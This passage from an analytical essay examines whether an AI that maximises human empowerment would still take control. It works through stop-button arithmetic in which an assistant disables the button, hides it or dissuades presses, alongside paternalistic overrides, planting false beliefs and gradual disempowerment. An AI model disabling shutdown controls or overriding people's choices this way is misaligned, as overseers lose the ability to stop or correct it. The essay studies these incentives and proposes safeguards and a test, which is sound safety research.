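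The formula also gives a bit the same weight for everyone, although the number of bits depends on how the robot lists each person's goals. If the robot listed making tea as eight goals for Anna but one for Ben, it would give Ben priority for no good reason.

Another judgement is whether to combine results across people or over time first. The robot compares people at each moment, then combines the results over time. If two people take turns having 3 bits and 1 bit, together they score 0.68 at every step, even if their lifetimes are equally good. The paper also describes calculating each person's lifetime power first, which it notes is more popular in welfare philosophy.

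Finally, the designer has to decide who counts. Heitzig and Potham's model has a fixed set of people, but the real population changes, and each additional person lowers the score unless their power is infinite. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each give a score of 1, but three give only 0.42. If one person has 1 bit and another has 3, the score is 0.68, and it would rise to 3 if the first person died and dropped out of the sum. A designer could avoid rewarding deaths by still counting the dead, as people with no power, but the robot would still have a reason to prevent births. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach will face problems of population ethics when it covers large groups.

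## Could an AI that maximises human empowerment still take control?

An AI that maximises human empowerment could still take control if its model predicted that people would have more options with the AI in charge. The objective also gives it reasons to hand power over, since power that people cannot use adds nothing to its score. Whether it takes control or hands power over depends on how the designer adds up influence over time and on what the AI expects people to do.

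In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes AI gaining power from people losing it, and asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. An AI that maximises human empowerment could become very powerful while the people around it also gained options.

### Why it might hand power over

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most optimistic argument. Like Franzmeyer and colleagues, Cannell reasons that extra options help with most goals, so the AI doesn't need a detailed account of a person's values. It can help them gain knowledge, wealth, health and influence, and they can decide how to use these.

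Cannell compares a selfish AI with an altruistic one. Both learn a model of the world that includes themselves and other people, and both predict possible futures. The selfish AI chooses the future in which it is most empowered, while the altruistic AI chooses the one in which other people are. Cannell adds that an AI that seeks your empowerment would also want you to have power over it.

Salge and Polani conjecture, without proof, that self-preservation and responsiveness would both follow from human empowerment over a long enough horizon. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, they argue that people build robots to increase their own options. A robot that responds reliably to a person increases what that person's actions can achieve, and a robot that keeps itself working can continue to do so. The usual open-loop calculation could not fully test this idea, because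 it does not allow for reacting to someone within the horizon.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives similar behaviour from the power to attain goals. The table combines its claims with Salge and Polani's.

| Behaviour | Why it raises human power | What the model of the person must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps itself working | It can prevent later losses | What the person could do without it |
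| Reacts reliably | The person's actions reach further | Their possible actions and what they can sense |
| Follows instructions | The person can plan around it | How they act on its commitments |
| Asks before irreversible acts | Mistakes become rarer and choices stay open | How often they make mistakes |
| Accepts a pause | Pausing is one more thing they can control | How often they would pause it and what they would lose |

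Instruction-following comes from the robot committing in advance to how it will respond to each instruction. Suppose it has a few buttons and can bind itself to a different policy for each. Together, the policies should serve as many of the person's possible goals as they can. To find them, the paper suggests a procedure like k-means clustering, a standard way of sorting data into groups. The robot starts with one goal per button and finds the best policy for each. It then assigns every other goal to the policy that serves it best, recomputes the policies and repeats. The person presses the button that suits their goal, so the robot never has to guess what they want.

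The supporting theorem covers a single, perfectly rational person who believes the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out. It shows that the robot does best by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway. The commitment makes the robot predictable, but doesn't make it obey an order that would lower its score.

The robot also has a reason to delay irreversible acts, because waiting keeps the person's choice open. It should still obey eventually, as with the doors in the hall. As the person's error rate increases, the best number of confirmations rises and then falls, because people who make many mistakes also reject correct commands by accident. This calculation assumes that the robot has already committed to obey after a set number of confirmations and cares only about present power. It therefore doesn't settle whether a robot with a long horizon would keep putting off the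 act.

### Power as a means

Salge and Polani illustrate their conjecture with a robot that must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth. Asimov's First Law forbids the scratch. A robot with a long enough horizon would scratch the person, because people would otherwise lose all the help those robots could give. Few people would object to the scratch, but the same reasoning would justify a worse injury if the robot predicted a larger gain, and it would be relying on its own forecast.

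Their paper also describes a game companion that saved itself first, let the player take minor damage, and then removed the threat to the player. The companion's reward included its own empowerment, so its behaviour doesn't test the conjecture.

Cannell expects even an altruistic AI to invest in its own improvement at first. The early plans of selfish and altruistic systems would look alike, so people could not tell the systems apart by what they said or did. Cannell suggests inspecting their internal workings and testing them in simulated worlds, where their plans might diverge sooner.

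Cannell's mathematical claim is that, as people give more weight to the distant future, the best plan for almost any goal approaches the best plan for empowerment. This is plausible for the early part of a plan, when most goals call for gathering resources, but it fails for the end, even without discounting. For example, in the five-cell corridor, someone who wants to be in cell 1 should go there and stay, but maximising empowerment at a two-step horizon keeps them in the centre.

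Control in the formal sense may also be useless to the people who have it. One commenter on Cannell's post imagines an AI that places a person in front of a box, encrypts whatever they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Twenty keystrokes on a 26-letter keyboard would give the person 94 bits of influence, though they couldn't foresee what any keystroke would do. The AI would have to take control of everything else to give the box this power.

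### Cannell and the commenters

Charlie Steiner objects that an AI that wants someone to be powerful would not want them to spend that power. It would gain by persuading or altering people to want power for its own sake, so people with very different aims would end up alike. Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people could produce wealth for them directly, without changing them, and that it would have to preserve their identity for "their" empowerment to mean anything. Steiner answers that the AI would treat identity only as a constraint, so it could still change anything about a person that its test of identity didn't cover.

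Another commenter argues that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI with an empowerment objective would have different goals for them than they have for themselves. Cannell thinks much of what people find fun, including most video games, comes from a drive for empowerment, and that the AI would therefore preserve it. Even if evolution favoured fun because it led to influence, people may still want fun that doesn't.

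JenniferRM, also in the comments, worries that pure optimisation could strip people of some higher virtue. Cannell takes this to be a concern about altruism and agrees that maximising one person's empowerment could be "a tragic failure". Cannell proposes empowering humanity, or agents in general, instead. This requires a rule for combining their interests.

Cannell's largest concession comes from the disagreement about discounting. A commenter raises the commitment problem, citing people who spend money on submarine trips and protesters who let others tie them to trees, and doubts that any fixed horizon would solve it. Cannell replies that many such choices exchange one kind of influence for another, since a submarine trip also provides a story to tell, but concedes that an expensive meal eaten alone is a real loss of options. Cannell therefore proposes using empowerment for the long term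 and learned human values for the short term, which is why the title says "almost".

This again requires inferring what people want. Cannell expects short-term wants to be easier to learn, which is reasonable for meals but less convincing for decisions that limit a person's options for decades, such as having a child or risking one's life for a cause.

### A stop button

This example shows how the incentive to keep control can arise. An assistant works for ten steps and maximises the sum of the person's empowerment over them. While it runs, the person has eight options at each step plus a working stop button, which makes nine options, or 3.17 bits. Stopping the assistant leaves the person four options, or 2 bits. If the assistant disables the button, the person still has the other eight options, or 3 bits. If the person presses the button, they do so right after the first step.

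| What happens | Step 1 (bits) | Each later step (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button works and nobody presses it | 3.17 | 3.17 | 31.70 |
| The button works and the person presses it | 3.17 | 2.00 | 21.17 |
| The assistant disables the button | 3.00 | 3.00 | 30.00 |

If the chance of a press is $p$, leaving the button working scores $31.70 - 10.53p$ on average. Disabling it scores more once $p$ exceeds about 16%. The assistant places no value on its own survival. It disables the button because the button adds only 0.17 bits per step, while a press removes 1.17.

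Making the assistant more useful lowers the chance of a press at which it would disable the button. If it gave the person 64 options instead of eight, it would disable the button at any chance above 0.6%. The original threshold also falls as the number of steps in the horizon grows, approaching 14.5%.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* studies a robot with a pause button, whose effect the person can undo, and a destroy button, whose effect is permanent. Each working button adds one bit to the person's power, and the robot's help adds $d$ bits. Let $p$ be the chance that the person has the robot paused at any step, and $\gamma$ the robot's discount factor. The paper shows that, approximately, the robot prefers having only the pause button working to having neither if $\gamma p d < 1$. In its numerical example, with 10 bits of help and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot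 keeps the pause button if $p$ is below about 1 in 11. It disables the destroy button unless the chance of a press is tiny.

The proof appears to overstate how much pausing the robot would tolerate. It scores $y$ bits of power as $-y^{-\xi\eta}$, whereas the paper's own objective implies $-2^{-\xi\eta y}$. Here $\xi$ and $\eta$ set the robot's aversion to inequality between people and over time. With the objective's formula and $\xi\eta = 1$, the condition becomes

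$$\gamma p\,(2^d - 1) < 1.$$

If the robot gave people 10 bits of help, it would keep the pause button only if they paused it in fewer than about one step in a thousand. So the claim that the robot will usually accept a pause holds only if its help is modest or people rarely use the button. Heitzig and Potham acknowledged in 2025 that a robot with a high estimate of its own helpfulness might disable even the pause button.

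### Changes that remove the incentive

In the ten-step example, the assistant disables the button because it adds up the empowerment of the states it expects the person to reach. A designer could instead score the capacity of the whole ten-step history once, from the start. A working button then always raises the score, because it adds histories the person could choose and they never have to press it. The capacity is 30.32 bits with the button and 30 without, regardless of how likely the person is to press it.

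The assistant must then stick to its original plan. If it recalculated after a press and could ignore it, it would do so, because obeying would give the person 18 bits of empowerment over the other nine steps and carrying on would give 27. To prevent this, either the button would have to cut the power directly or the assistant's commitment to its plan would have to be binding.

Another change would give the assistant 3 bits of credit for every step after a press, as if it were still running. Even if a press were certain, the assistant would then get a total of 30.17 bits, more than the 30 for disabling the button. But it would get this credit whatever happened to the person afterwards, so it would have no reason to leave them able to cope without it.

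Making the stop reversible helps if people restart the assistant soon. A restart button gives the person five options, or 2.32 bits of empowerment, during a pause. The assistant would then accept a guaranteed pause of up to two steps, but not three.

Counting the stop as more than one option is a poor solution, because the button would have to count as about 4,088 ordinary options for the assistant to accept a certain, permanent stop. A rule against disabling the button would prevent that, but the assistant could still gain by hiding the button or talking the person out of pressing it.

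The example also assumes that stopping the assistant always reduces the person's options. Suppose people press the button only when the assistant has gone wrong and would otherwise leave them with no choices. Each press then saves 18 bits, and the assistant should keep the button however often it expects people to press it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests building in this possibility by having the robot assume a small chance of becoming corrupted and working against human power from then on. That should give it a reason to preserve people's ability to stop it, provided it expects them to recognise when something is wrong.

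### Soft maximisation

Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot always to take the action with the highest score. In soft maximisation, it chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) \propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)},$$

where $Q_r$ is the long-term human power, in bits, that the robot expects after the action. The number $\beta_r$ controls how strongly it favours high scores. With $\beta_r = 5$, the final value in their 2025 experiment, an action that scores one bit more than the only alternative is 32 times as likely.

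The robot's choices are partly random because the score will be wrong in places. An action may look empowering because the model contains an error or the formula misses some aspect of power. A robot that fully maximises the score will seek out such errors. One with a lower $\beta_r$, which makes its choices more random, exploits them less often. But lowering $\beta_r$ also makes the robot more often take actions that it correctly predicts will harm people's power.

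Soft maximisation therefore doesn't remove an incentive to disable a stop button. If the assistant in the example used its ten-step totals as $Q_r$ with $\beta_r = 1$, and expected a press half the time, it would disable the button 92% of the time. If it expected no press, it would still disable the button 24% of the time. Raising $\beta_r$ to 5 cuts that rate to 0.3%, but an assistant that faced the same choice 100 times would have a 24% chance of disabling the button at least once. A designer would need a separate safeguard for irreversible acts.

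### Mistakes about people

An assistant may also misjudge what a person can do. Cannell notes that some sequence of keystrokes would give any internet user control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts that wealth as already within their reach, although nobody could work out the sequence. An AI that relied on this measure might see no need to help a poor person. Cannell proposes counting only actions that the person could feasibly find, which requires a model of how they think.

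The assistant also has to decide whose empowerment to maximise. If its definition left out some people, it could take control from them without lowering its objective. Cannell would accept a broad definition that might include animals and other agents, and says that an AI serving a narrow group might try to end human reproduction. A commenter doubts that the concept of empowerment is clear enough to extend to unusual cases, and asks how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle.

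### Paternalism

Even an assistant with an accurate model may override people's choices. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a robot that cares about future power will provide the means for self-harm only if it thinks the person is very unlikely to use them that way. It may also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would lead them to cooperate less. The paper suggests a penalty for such false beliefs.

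How protective the assistant is depends heavily on its horizon. Suppose someone has eight options a day and wants to go on a dive with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Allowing the dive adds a ninth option for one day, which increases the person's empowerment by 0.17 bits. Over 50 days, the risk of death reduces expected empowerment by 0.15 bits, so the assistant allows the dive. Over 1,000 days, the reduction is 3 bits, so the assistant prevents it. Salge and Polani compare long horizons to environmental laws, which restrict people now to prevent later damage. However, people have no procedure for contesting and overturning an assistant's forecast, as they do for laws.

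JenniferRM asks what Cannell's AI would do if someone decided to die after centuries of a full life. Cannell accepts that this would conflict with the AI's objective, and argues that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, because most people would choose to remove the suffering behind it if they could. That argument is strongest when a treatable illness has caused the wish to die, but it doesn't cover someone who has considered the alternatives and still refuses them. One commenter replies that the proposal would have failed if people had to overpower or negotiate with the AI over a valid choice.

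An assistant that offered help and waited for consent would avoid much of this, as another comment suggests. But it would have to require consent before acting, because if it only counted consent as one more option, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it.

### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and participation. As AI takes over that work, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and losing influence in one area can make people lose it faster in others.

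An assistant that maximises empowerment could contribute to this by making people dependent on it. In the stop-button example, the person's score while the assistant runs is the same whether or not they could manage alone. If they lost the skills that gave them four options without it, the assistant would disable the button at a 6% chance of a press instead of 16%. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume it might break down at any time, which would give it a reason to preserve what people can do without it.

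Scores for individuals can also miss a loss of collective power. Suppose a million people vote on a yes-or-no question. Together they control one bit, but a single vote almost never decides the result, so each person's empowerment from voting is close to zero. If an AI made the decision itself and gave everyone an extra option for breakfast, every individual score would rise. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions an alternative to individual scores that also measures what groups can achieve together, which could reflect the loss of the vote.

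### An experiment that would separate the two cases

Heitzig and Potham's key-and-door experiment cannot settle the question because it had no stop button. A better test would put an assistant in a simulated house with supplies to gather, a charger to protect and a stop button that it could disable. Researchers would train some assistants on summed empowerment, some on capacity scored once from the start and some on the power to attain goals. They would compare these with a task-trained assistant.

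The experiment would have to continue after the assistant had gathered resources, since it should gather them whether the optimistic or the pessimistic case is right. The simulated person would then try to spend the supplies on something that permanently reduced their options. Researchers would also vary, one at a time, how likely the person is to press the button, how valuable the assistant's help is and how accurately it models the person. In some trials, the person would press the button for a good reason that the assistant's model leaves out. If the optimistic case is right, the assistant should release the supplies and leave the button working even when it expects frequent presses. If the pessimistic case is right, it should hold on to the supplies and disable the button more often as presses become more likely or its help becomes more valuable.
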